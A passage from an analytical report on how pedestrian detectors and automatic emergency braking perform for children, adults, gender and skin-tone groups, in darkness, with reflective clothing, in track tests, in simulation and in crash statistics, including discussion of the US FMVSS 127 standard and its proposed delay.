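| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.12 | 26.57 | 3.87 | 4.16 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.62 | 53.47 | 30.86 | 32.90 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.74 | 50.42 | 33.49 | 35.25 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.58 | 46.53 | 29.76 | 30.97 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.69 | 61.25 | 40.28 | 41.62 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
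| Average | 23.75 | 43.89 | 20.32 | 21.52 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The average gaps by gender (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points) were small. Every detector missed children more often than adults in all four test sets (EuroCity Persons counts as two, one for day and one for night), and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set.

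The average understates how unequal the best detectors were. Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 27% of children, so it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. PRNet, the worst detector, was only 1.4 times as likely to miss a child, because it missed so many adults too. Cascade R-CNN is still the better choice, since it missed far fewer children than PRNet. But its overall miss rate was just under 6%, close to its rate for adults, because children were only 3% of the people in the test.

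Darkness made detection worse for every group. The averages over all eight detectors, in percent, were:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.80 | 37.72 |
| Children | 41.25 | 63.20 |
| Men | 17.24 | 33.20 |
| Women | 17.32 | 36.57 |
| Lighter skin | 27.31 | 47.17 |
| Darker skin | 27.16 | 44.01 |

The age gap grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. Both gaps exceed the overall gap of 20.14 because about 26% of the adults appeared in night images, compared with 12% of the children, and the extra night images raised the adults' overall miss rate. A developer who looked only at the overall gap would underestimate how much worse the detectors do on children than on adults in the same light.

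Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the bias against children. This is clear for the four general detectors, where the gap between children and adults widened by 6 to 14 points. The gap narrowed for three of the four pedestrian detectors because they missed most adults at night as well. Calculating back from the night percentages gives only 71 children in the night images, of whom YOLOX missed 39.

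The gender gap in miss rate was almost zero by day but 3.37 percentage points at night. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, six of them significantly. Women's smaller average height doesn't explain this by itself, since it should matter by day too. The gap also widened in low-contrast images, so women's clothing may have stood out less against dark backgrounds, but there were no clothing labels to test this. Only about 60% of the age-labeled people in the EuroCity night images also had a gender label, and they are probably easier to detect than the rest because an annotator could recognize their gender in the dark.

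### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

An earlier version of the same study reported a large skin-tone gap, and that version reached the public. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, said that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians and that a major cause was the larger number of light-skinned people in training images. The Next Web's *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023) described "major age and race biases". The OECD's incident monitor filed the press coverage as an "AI incident" under *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) and listed physical injury and death among the types of harm, although the researchers had only run detectors on recorded images.

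In the later version, the gap is 0.44 points and in the opposite direction, because the detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. Both versions report results for images without rain, so the two can be compared on those images. The table shows miss rates in percent.

| Detector | Lighter skin, earlier version | Darker skin, earlier version | Lighter skin, later version | Darker skin, later version |
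|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5 | 33.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet | 8.8 | 33.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Average of the other six | 32.2 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 33.3 |

In the earlier version, YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for 6.4 points of the 7.36-point average gap in these images. That version concluded that one-stage detectors, the faster type to which both belong, discriminate particularly against dark-skinned pedestrians. In the later version, both detectors miss lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people.

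Between the two versions, the miss rate fell by about 30 points for darker-skinned people but only about two for lighter-skinned people. A stronger model would normally do better on both groups, so an error in the first evaluation seems a more likely explanation. The age gap hardly changed (in images without rain, it was 21.95 points in the earlier version and 21.28 in the later one), which is a good reason to trust it more than the skin-tone result.

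The 2019 study's appendix had already reported a test in which the gap disappeared. Wilson and colleagues ran their eight COCO-trained detectors on BDD100K's much larger training set, which those detectors had never seen. It includes 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, the same 3,513 whose labels Li and colleagues later used. At 75% overlap, the detectors scored 62.0% for lighter-skinned people and 62.2% for darker-skinned people. At 50% overlap, the scores were 90.7% and 93.2%. This agrees with the later version of Li and colleagues' results, in which all four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often.

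The evidence does not rule out every skin-tone effect. When Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from the larger set, a gap of 3.5 points reappeared at 75% overlap. Three of the pedestrian detectors in Li and colleagues' table also missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. But neither study now supports a large or consistent disadvantage for darker-skinned people in whether the detector reports them at all.

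*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older claim, citing Wilson and colleagues for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. In the original paper, the 2.8-point gap is for one detector across all images, and that detector did better on darker-skinned people at night.

### Standing still, seen from the side or half hidden

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied body position and occlusion, where something hides part of the person. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, almost ten times as many as Li and colleagues had labelled for age. They could include so many because the dataset already recorded where each person's joints were, which joints were hidden and which way the person was facing, so a program could sort the people into groups. For example, it put someone in the "aligned" group if both knees were nearly straight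 and the legs were close together, which usually means the person is standing still.

They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025. Keeping only reports with a confidence score of at least 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The average differences between groups were:

| Comparison | Increase in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|
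| Legs straight and together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight, compared with an elbow bent by 90° or more | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side, compared with the back | 6.3 |
| An ankle, knee or hip hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 |

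The side view is especially important for braking, because people crossing the road usually have their side to the car. A parked car typically hides the legs of someone stepping out from behind it. The figure for each joint, including the 21.1 points for a single ankle, also includes the effect of whatever else is hidden with it. A car that hides someone's ankles, for example, often hides the knees and hips too.

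Occlusion could also account for some of the 6.8-point difference for leg position, since people who stand still often wait in groups or beside parked cars. The body's outline could contribute too, because separated legs are a distinctive shape, while a person with legs together and arms down may look more like a post. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

The share of people missed rose sharply with the confidence threshold. The small version of YOLOv12, without extra training on pedestrians, missed 5.9% of people when every detection counted, whatever its confidence, 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5, and 62.0% at 0.75. The miss rate of the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%.

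Extra training on pedestrian images had mixed effects on YOLOv12. At a threshold of 0.25, the increase in misses when the left ankle was hidden fell from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points. But the difference between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, so a developer who retrains a detector to reduce one kind of miss has to measure the others again.

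### Why detectors miss children more

Children are shorter than adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes than detected ones, and that children tended to have smaller boxes than adults. Size is therefore a plausible explanation for the age gap, but these findings don't show how much of the gap it accounts for. To find out, researchers would have to compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap vanished, a higher-resolution camera might be enough to remove it, but if part of it remained, detectors would also have to learn what children look like.

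Brandão tried to separate age from size by using only people fairly close to the camera. This removes the smallest figures, but the children who remain are still shorter than the adults.

When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total, every difference by pose and occlusion kept its direction. The difference for leg position changed by only 0.1 points, and the other pose differences changed by at most 1.4. Small size in the image therefore can't be the main reason detectors miss people who are standing still or seen from the side.

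Detectors may miss small pedestrians partly because their training data contains too few small objects. *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, a 2025 study of errors in pedestrian labels, gave this explanation for why its detectors rarely reported small pedestrians. Children are at a disadvantage because they are both small and rare. They made up 7% of the people in Brandão's set and 3% in Li and colleagues' sets. Brandão points out that about 18% of France's population was under 15, but that children are often at school when people take street photographs.

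Rarity alone doesn't predict which groups a detector will miss. BDD100K's training set has about three and a half times as many labelled lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones, yet the detectors tested on it show no consistent gap between the two groups at 50% overlap. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' images, straight arms were three times as common as bent ones, yet detectors missed people with straight arms more often. The arm counts come from the test images, and the detectors may have learned from images with a different mix. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that adding more pictures of a group will always close its gap.

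Occlusion probably explains little of the measured age gap, because Li and colleagues labelled only people with little or nothing hiding them. On real streets, occlusion could make the gap larger, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a small child. Brandão suggested that posture also makes children harder to detect, because they run, play and bend down more. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors did better on people with bent or separated legs, which suggests that running makes people easier to detect. Their categories are less informative about a child who is crouching to pick something up.

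Low contrast widened the age gap for all four general detectors, but the gap was large at every level of contrast, so poor contrast can't be its main cause. Rain had little effect on the average gap, which was 21.28 points without rain and 21.57 in rain, though the percentages imply that the rainy images included only 20 children.

A mismatch between training and test images probably explains the very high miss rates of the four pedestrian detectors. The people in BDD100K with skin-tone labels are large and close to the camera, so they should be easy to detect, and the general detectors missed only 3% to 8% of them. The pedestrian detectors missed 43% to 65%, a higher rate than for adults overall, so size can't be the reason. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN trained on CityPersons, which consists of daytime images. If Li and colleagues used versions with the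 same training, both night scenes and American streets were new to those detectors.

The average miss rate of 43.89% for children therefore reflects difficulty with both children and unfamiliar images. The general detectors' range of 26% to 44% is a better guide to the difficulty with children. Even among these detectors, the gap between children and adults was at least 20 points, so unfamiliar images alone don't explain it.

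### Limits of the images and labels

All of these studies test detectors on single camera images. As Brandão notes, a car's camera captures many images of the same pedestrian as the car approaches, and the car may also have lidar. Tests on unrelated images can't show whether a detector that misses 27% of children would keep missing the same children as the car gets closer. The detectors are also research models. A carmaker's own detector, with more training data and several sensors, could have a lower miss rate or a different pattern of misses.

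Li and colleagues' annotators judged age from appearance, without knowing the pedestrians' real ages. They agreed closely, with scores between 0.83 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they probably used height as a clue, so they may have labelled short adults as children and tall twelve-year-olds as adults. This would make the "child" group shorter on average than real children and exaggerate the part of the gap that comes from size. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark from Meta with 31,702 images of people, more accurately describes its labels as "perceived" age and gender presentation.

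Better labels are still scarce. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project to give slower pedestrians more time at traffic lights, found only one public collection with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, also says that standard collections lack age labels. *InsightBoard* (2026) describes a tool that shows developers a detector's results by group during training, and its example uses YOLOX and BDD100K. The paper's pilot data list 6,293 adults and 3,051 "young" people. Li and colleagues also found 6,293 adults in BDD100K, but only 190 children. The two counts must use different definitions of a child, and a miss rate for children means little unless the term is defined.

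For braking, the most serious limit of these studies is that they leave out small figures. Li and colleagues used the common "reasonable" subset, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. Missing anyone outside such a subset does not lower a detector's benchmark score. Khoshkdahan and colleagues set their minimum at 60 pixels because smaller figures had no pose labels. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes a way of sorting errors that includes the ignored pedestrians in CityPersons.

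With the camera and brakes assumed earlier, the 50-pixel minimum excludes a child 1.1 m tall from every image taken early enough for a car travelling at 54 km/h or more to stop. Wilson and colleagues' minimum of 10,000 pixels is stricter. A box of that area might be 160 pixels tall and 63 wide. With the same camera, a 1.75 m adult would fill it at a distance of about 11 m, which is less than the 14 m a car travelling at 40 km/h needs to stop.

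Thermal cameras, which can help at night, often have fewer pixels, so the problem is worse for them. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a collection of paired thermal and ordinary images, calculates that a 1 m tall child 50 m away would appear 17 or 23 pixels tall with the two thermal sensors in its own collection, and 12 pixels tall in an older collection from the company FLIR. More than 35% of the people that annotators marked in the collections the paper compares are 29 pixels tall or smaller.

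## Track and simulator tests in darkness, at speed and with unusual clothing

Benchmark studies run a detector on stored photographs. A track test is closed-loop, meaning that the detector's output changes how the car moves, which changes what its sensors record next. The car's sensors, tracker, planner and brakes work together, and the tester records whether the car hits a dummy. If the detector misses the dummy in frame after frame, the car hits it, so the tester doesn't have to assume that errors in successive frames are independent. But a collision alone doesn't show which part of the system failed.

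### A night crossing at 40 km/h

The American Automobile Association (AAA) used a typical setup in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its testers drove four cars at 40 km/h along a straight, dry road towards an adult dummy 1.8 m tall. A robotic platform carried the dummy across the road at walking pace, starting 4 m from the middle of the car's path. Assuming the dummy sped up evenly over the first metre, it began to move about 3.6 seconds before the car would have hit it, when the car was about 40 m away.

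At night the cars used low beams, and there were no street lights. When a car gave a collision warning, the test driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer. Each car made five runs in each condition, with the dummy either in ordinary clothes or in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that US road workers wear. These are the numbers of runs in which the car avoided the dummy:

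| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All (out of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

These four models have improved a great deal. When AAA ran the same night test on the 2019 versions, none of them gave a warning or braked in 16 runs.

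The newer systems hit the dummy about 40% of the time after dark. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported this figure as the rate at which they failed to detect it, but only three of the eight night collisions with the dummy in ordinary clothes happened without any warning or braking. In the other five, the car braked but still hit the dummy, at between 11 and 35 km/h.

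By day the Accord always started braking about 1.0 second before the predicted collision. At night it started 0.5 to 0.9 seconds before, when it braked at all. The Camry started at least 1.15 seconds before in every run, day or night. At night the Camry's detector probably reported the dummy early enough for the planner to wait for its usual braking point, whereas the Accord's detector reported it after that point had passed. At the hardest braking AAA usually recorded, about 1 g, a car needs 6.3 m to stop from 40 km/h. In one run the Accord started braking 5.9 m away, too late to stop in time.

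Some collisions happened even though the car had detected the dummy. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla gave a warning more than two seconds before the predicted collision in all five runs, but never applied its emergency brakes. It avoided the dummy in three runs only because an electric car slows down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and in the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. If the driver had ignored the warning and kept a foot on the accelerator, the car would not have slowed at all. The two collisions belong to the planning term in the earlier split of the risk.

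Two of the Malibu's night runs are harder to explain. In one, it started braking 8.8 m from the dummy and hit it at 35 km/h, but in the other it started braking at 8.9 m and stopped 1.2 m short. The detector may have briefly missed the dummy after braking began, or the system may have braked gently until the detection was more certain. AAA measured the car's movement but not the detector's output, so its data can't show whether either explanation is right.

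### Higher speeds and longer headlight beams

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) gives the clearest comparison of speeds for the four older cars. In daylight at 32 km/h, they avoided hitting an adult crossing the road in 40% of runs. At 48 km/h, three of them slowed by less than 8 km/h in their first run. With two adults standing beside the road, the cars avoided a collision in 20% of runs at 32 km/h. At 48 km/h, AAA recorded only one car avoiding a collision, in one of five runs.

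These cars avoided a child dummy in only 11% of runs at 32 km/h. This is not a fair comparison with the 40% for adults, because the child ran out from between two parked cars while the adult crossed in the open. The child was visible for less time, so even a detector equally good at detecting children and adults would have done worse in the child test.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group backed by US insurers, published a night test of 23 cars in 2022. More than half either failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late, according to Fortune (2022). The cars drove at about 20 and 40 km/h in the crossing tests, and at 40 and 60 km/h in the parallel tests, where the dummy faced along the road. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, none of the cars with the second-best rating, "advanced", avoided the dummy in the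 60 km/h parallel test. In the other three tests, most of them avoided it with high beams, but most had difficulty with low beams.

A camera can't detect a pedestrian the headlights haven't reached, so how far away a detector can first detect someone at night depends partly on the lamps and on whether the driver has switched to high beams. A guarantee for night driving has to include an assumption about which beams are on.

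### Clothes that help drivers but not detectors

Reflective clothing ought to help with darkness, and for human drivers it does. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes what it did for three 2023 cars. An adult dummy crossed in front of each car at 40 km/h, wearing black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Light towers lit the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the level that the US government recommends. With low beams, two of the cars reduced their speed by these averages before reaching the dummy:

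| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run except one. In that run, with the strips at 10 lux, it still slowed by more than 80%. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), the journal paper on the same test, reports that 84% of runs ended in a collision for the CR-V, 88% for the CX-5 and 2% for the Forester.

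More light did not always help. The CR-V slowed less for the white clothes at 20 lux than at 10. The CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes on an unlit road, but less at 20 lux. Street lighting raised the CX-5's speed reduction from 30% to 84% for black clothing but left it at zero for the reflective strips, so an engineer who tested only black clothing would wrongly conclude that lighting largely solves the car's problem.

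IIHS placed the strips on the limbs and joints because the movement of these parts lets human drivers quickly recognize a walking person. Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the cars' sensors, but IIHS does not know why. The paper suggests that the hardware may be inadequate or that the detection algorithms may be "too brittle" to handle variations in how people look at night. The Forester's results show that a production car can avoid both problems, at least at 40 km/h.

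AAA's results at night are also mixed. High-visibility clothing raised the number of avoided collisions from 12 to 13, but the Accord went from responding in three of five runs to responding in none. With so few runs, this could be luck. If clothing made no difference, the chance that all three of the Accord's responses would fall among the runs with ordinary clothes is 1 in 12. Luck is a less likely explanation given that the CR-V, also a Honda, did not respond to the reflective jacket or the strips at any level of lighting. The people most likely to wear such clothes at night, including road workers and emergency crews, are often on foot beside moving traffic.

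### What the US standard demands

The US rule for AEB is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. As amended by NHTSA (2024), it requires pedestrian AEB to work at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The upper limit is close to the 72 km/h in the earlier example, where a detector had only five useful frames. The track tests use adult and child dummies in daylight, and the night tests cover both low and high beams. A car fails if it touches the dummy. Two further tests check that the car does not brake unnecessarily.

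The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, objected that the no-contact rule was impractical. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass a test if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. The agency refused both requests.

The number of permitted runs strongly affects a car's chance of passing. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 90% of runs, and the results are independent. Its chance of succeeding in at least five of seven runs is 97%. Over 20 combinations of speed, light and scenario, its chance of passing everything is 12% with single runs and 59% with the five-of-seven rule. To have a 95% chance of passing all 20 single runs, a car would have to avoid the dummy 99.7% of the time. NHTSA's rule therefore pushes carmakers towards high reliability in the tested scenarios.

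The Alliance also pointed to NHTSA's tests, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers 1.7 m in that time. The Accord and the Malibu stopped only 1.1 to 1.4 m short of the dummy in ordinary clothes when they avoided it at night, so braking 0.15 seconds later could have caused a collision each time. NHTSA replied that manufacturers control how much their cars vary and must make every car they sell meet the standard.

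The agency defended the 2029 deadline by citing a car that had met the requirements and cost less than the average new car. It also noted that the share of cars that avoided the target in every run of an IIHS test at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. But the target was a stationary car, which is much larger than a pedestrian, so the improvement is weak evidence of progress in detecting people in the dark.

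### The proposal to wait until 2031

NHTSA's view had changed by 24 November 2026, when it proposed the delay to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The agency's release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, bases the proposal on preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The release does not give the number of cars, their speeds or the collision rates. The agency has asked for public comments and data, including on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. A separate court challenge to the standard had been on hold since February 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

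Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay". The group's president, Cathy Chase, argued that the industry already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She said the Department of Transportation is meanwhile speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. She also opposed any weakening of the requirements.

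The 90% figure is weak evidence because it counts every car that has the system, whether or not it would pass. All four cars AAA tested had pedestrian AEB, but two hit the dummy in most of their night runs. The Camry and the Forester are better evidence for Chase's side, since they show that cars already on sale can reliably avoid an adult dummy in the dark at 40 km/h. Neither result shows what happens near 73 km/h. Whether carmakers could have met the 2029 deadline depends mainly on performance at those higher speeds, for which NHTSA's release gives no figures.

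Carmakers will also face pressure from consumer ratings. NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian AEB to its ratings by one model year, and the ratings for 2027 models include it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced in September 2026 that 102 models had met new criteria, but in a separate set of tests. Those tests measure injuries when a car's hood or bumper strikes a model of a head or leg, so a car with no pedestrian detector could pass them.

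### Passing a known test

Carmakers know the test scenarios in advance. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that they have become good at passing the standard tests, but "you go outside of those standards, and the performance is less effective". The CR-V may be an example. It earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, but hit the dummy in 84% of runs in the clothing study. Clothing can't fully explain the difference, because the CR-V also failed to slow for the dummy in plain black with low beams on an unlit road. The IIHS rating also included runs with high beams, which helped the CR-V.

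A car that fails one run in five would still have about a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of passing five runs in a row. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but only for the same dummy crossing the same road. Detector B in the earlier example always missed the same 4% of people, and it could pass a thousand identical runs if the dummy did not resemble any of them.

The recent tests by AAA and IIHS used one adult figure on a clear track and no child, although the higher miss rate for children was the largest and most consistent gap between groups of people in the benchmark studies. AAA's 2019 test did include a child, but the parked cars make it impossible to isolate the effect of size. So there is little direct evidence on whether a current production car, with its own detector and several sensors, is worse at stopping for a child than for an adult in the same position.

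NHTSA acknowledged in its answer to the Alliance that a standard can't cover all the variability of real roads, which it wrote "cannot be tested in an efficient way" through such a rule. The limit applies to false alarms too. A carmaker could lower the confidence threshold to pass more pedestrian tests, and two false-activation tests are far too few to reveal a system that brakes unnecessarily once every few hours.

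### Fog, body size and skin tone in simulation

A simulator can place different people in the same street and change only the weather. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) used the CARLA simulator this way to test DETR, a general detector trained on ordinary photographs. The simulator's autopilot drove a car around a town while a camera took a picture every five seconds. Each experiment used one type of pedestrian and one level of fog, and produced about 1,000 images. DETR did not control the car, so this was not a closed-loop test and a missed pedestrian could not lead to a collision.

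The researchers measured average recall, here the mean of recall at required overlaps from 50% to 95%, so a badly placed box counts as a partial failure. The largest differences they found between groups, in percentage points, were:

| Fog | By body size | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 4.71 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

DETR was worse at detecting small figures, which represented children, at every level of fog. The gap between body sizes shrank by about two-thirds as the fog thickened to 75%, then grew again in the thickest fog. Detection became worse for figures of all sizes as the fog increased, so the smaller gap did not mean that children were detected more reliably.

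If a detector's recall is $R_A$ for adults and $R_C$ for children, the gap $R_A - R_C$ cannot exceed $R_A$, so it has to shrink as fog drives adult recall towards zero. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 20% for adults and from 80% to 12% for children. The gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the detector now misses 88% of children instead of 20%. Children's recall also falls relative to adults', from 89% of adult recall to 60%.

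The CR-V is a real example of the same effect. On the unlit road with low beams, its speed reduction was zero for all four outfits, so there was no gap between them. At 10 lux, the gap between white clothes and the reflective jacket was 95 points, even though no outfit did worse than in the dark and two did better. A developer who reports only the gap between groups could present a total failure as perfect equality, so the developer must also report the recall for each group.

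Distance also mattered. Pathiraja and colleagues found that DETR's confidence did not differ by body size for pedestrians close to the car. This fits the idea that size in the image explains part of the age gap, but it is not very reassuring at high speed, when the car has to detect a child from far away.

To test for differences by skin tone, the researchers darkened the photographs in FACET by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor. Across the whole collection, DETR had higher recall for lighter-skinned people at every level of darkness. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, recall was higher for darker-skinned people. There was little difference in photographs taken in naturally dim light, but DETR did better on lighter-skinned people in well-lit ones. Because the gap changes direction with the choice of photographs, it probably reflects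 who appears with whom and in what kind of scene, as the researchers suspect. The results give no more support than the benchmark studies do for a consistent disadvantage for either group.

In CARLA, skin tone made little difference, but the simulator had only one suitable figure for each skin tone, with just the face and hands uncovered. It had 50 pedestrians in total, and the researchers could not easily change the pedestrians' clothes. The weather was sometimes unrealistic, since adding clouds darkened the sky but brightened the street.

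## Crash statistics and accident investigations

Unlike track tests, crash records cover real pedestrians in everyday lighting and clothing. They contain much less detail, though, and usually show that a car hit someone but not what the detector reported in the seconds before. Statistics from many crashes can show whether a system helps overall, and a few detailed investigations show how a particular failure developed.

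### Cars with and without pedestrian braking

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB, which was then an optional extra. The study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving 2017 to 2020 models, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022).

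Comparing cars of the same model removes differences in size, shape and brakes, but not differences between drivers. People who pay extra for AEB may be more careful, drive less or live on quieter streets, and any of these would make the system look better than it is. Cicchino used two methods to deal with this.

The first method counts pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. It adjusts for the driver's age and gender, the state, the calendar year and the quality of the headlights, as IIHS (2022) explained in a petition. Its weakness is that it does not account for distance driven, and one insured car may cover 5,000 km in a year while another covers 50,000.

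The second method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses another type of crash as a stand-in for how much people drive the car, and where. Cicchino chose crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, because pedestrian AEB should have no effect on them. If $P$ is the number of pedestrian crashes and $R$ the number of times the cars were hit from behind, the comparison is

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P_{\text{with}}/R_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}/R_{\text{without}}}$$

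For example, if cars with AEB have 73 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars without it have 100, the ratio is 0.73, a reduction of 27%. The method overstates the benefit if AEB brakes unnecessarily and causes more cars to be hit from behind. If these crashes rose by 5%, a system that prevented no pedestrian crashes would appear to prevent about 5% of them.

The two methods have different weaknesses but gave similar answers. Pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27% and those with injuries by 29% to 30%, and both results were statistically significant. For nearly 650 of the crashes, IIHS also knew the light, the speed limit and what the car was doing:

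| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB |
|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | −33% |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | −32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | −34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

The results for dark roads and fast roads probably overlap, since fast roads often have no street lights. Because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, these results mean that a 27% reduction in crashes could come with a much smaller reduction in deaths.

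The finding of "no difference" is also imprecise. IIHS's release gives no confidence intervals, but small numbers of crashes limit the precision of any estimate. Suppose that 60 of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads at night, split evenly between cars with and without AEB after adjusting for exposure. The 95% interval for the ratio would then run from about 0.60 to 1.66, or from 40% fewer crashes with AEB to 66% more. Cicchino more cautiously reports no evidence that the system was effective in these conditions. A true effect near zero is plausible for cars of that age, since none of the 2019 models in AAA's night track tests responded to the dummy. Newer cars do better in the dark, so the result may no longer hold for them.

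These percentages are not estimates of recall. A detector could report 95% of pedestrians in time and still prevent only a quarter of crashes, if the people it misses are mostly those whom drivers also fail to see. The figures also include crashes that drivers avoided by responding to a warning. The lack of benefit in turns may have little to do with recognizing people, because a pedestrian beside a turning car can be outside the sensors' field of view or the predicted path until very late.

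Larger samples would narrow the intervals. The largest come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA combine equipment data for individual cars with police reports. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that PARTS's January 2025 study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by up to 52% in newer models. A November 2025 study, summarized in PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, with the best results for 2021 to 2023 models. These results show that AEB is improving, but they cover collisions with other vehicles, so the 52% and 60% figures don't apply to pedestrians.

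### Driverless fleets

A driverless car's crash rate tests the whole system more directly, because no driver can make up for a missed pedestrian. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest record. Its analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

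The baseline is an estimate of how many crashes, regardless of fault, average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets and counts only the miles its own cars drove without a human driver. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat this baseline without being better than an attentive driver.

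Waymo also publishes the absolute differences, from which the number of crashes can be calculated. The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes with injuries, so the baseline was about 1,026 and the fleet had about 185. For serious crashes, Waymo gives a difference of 55, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened.

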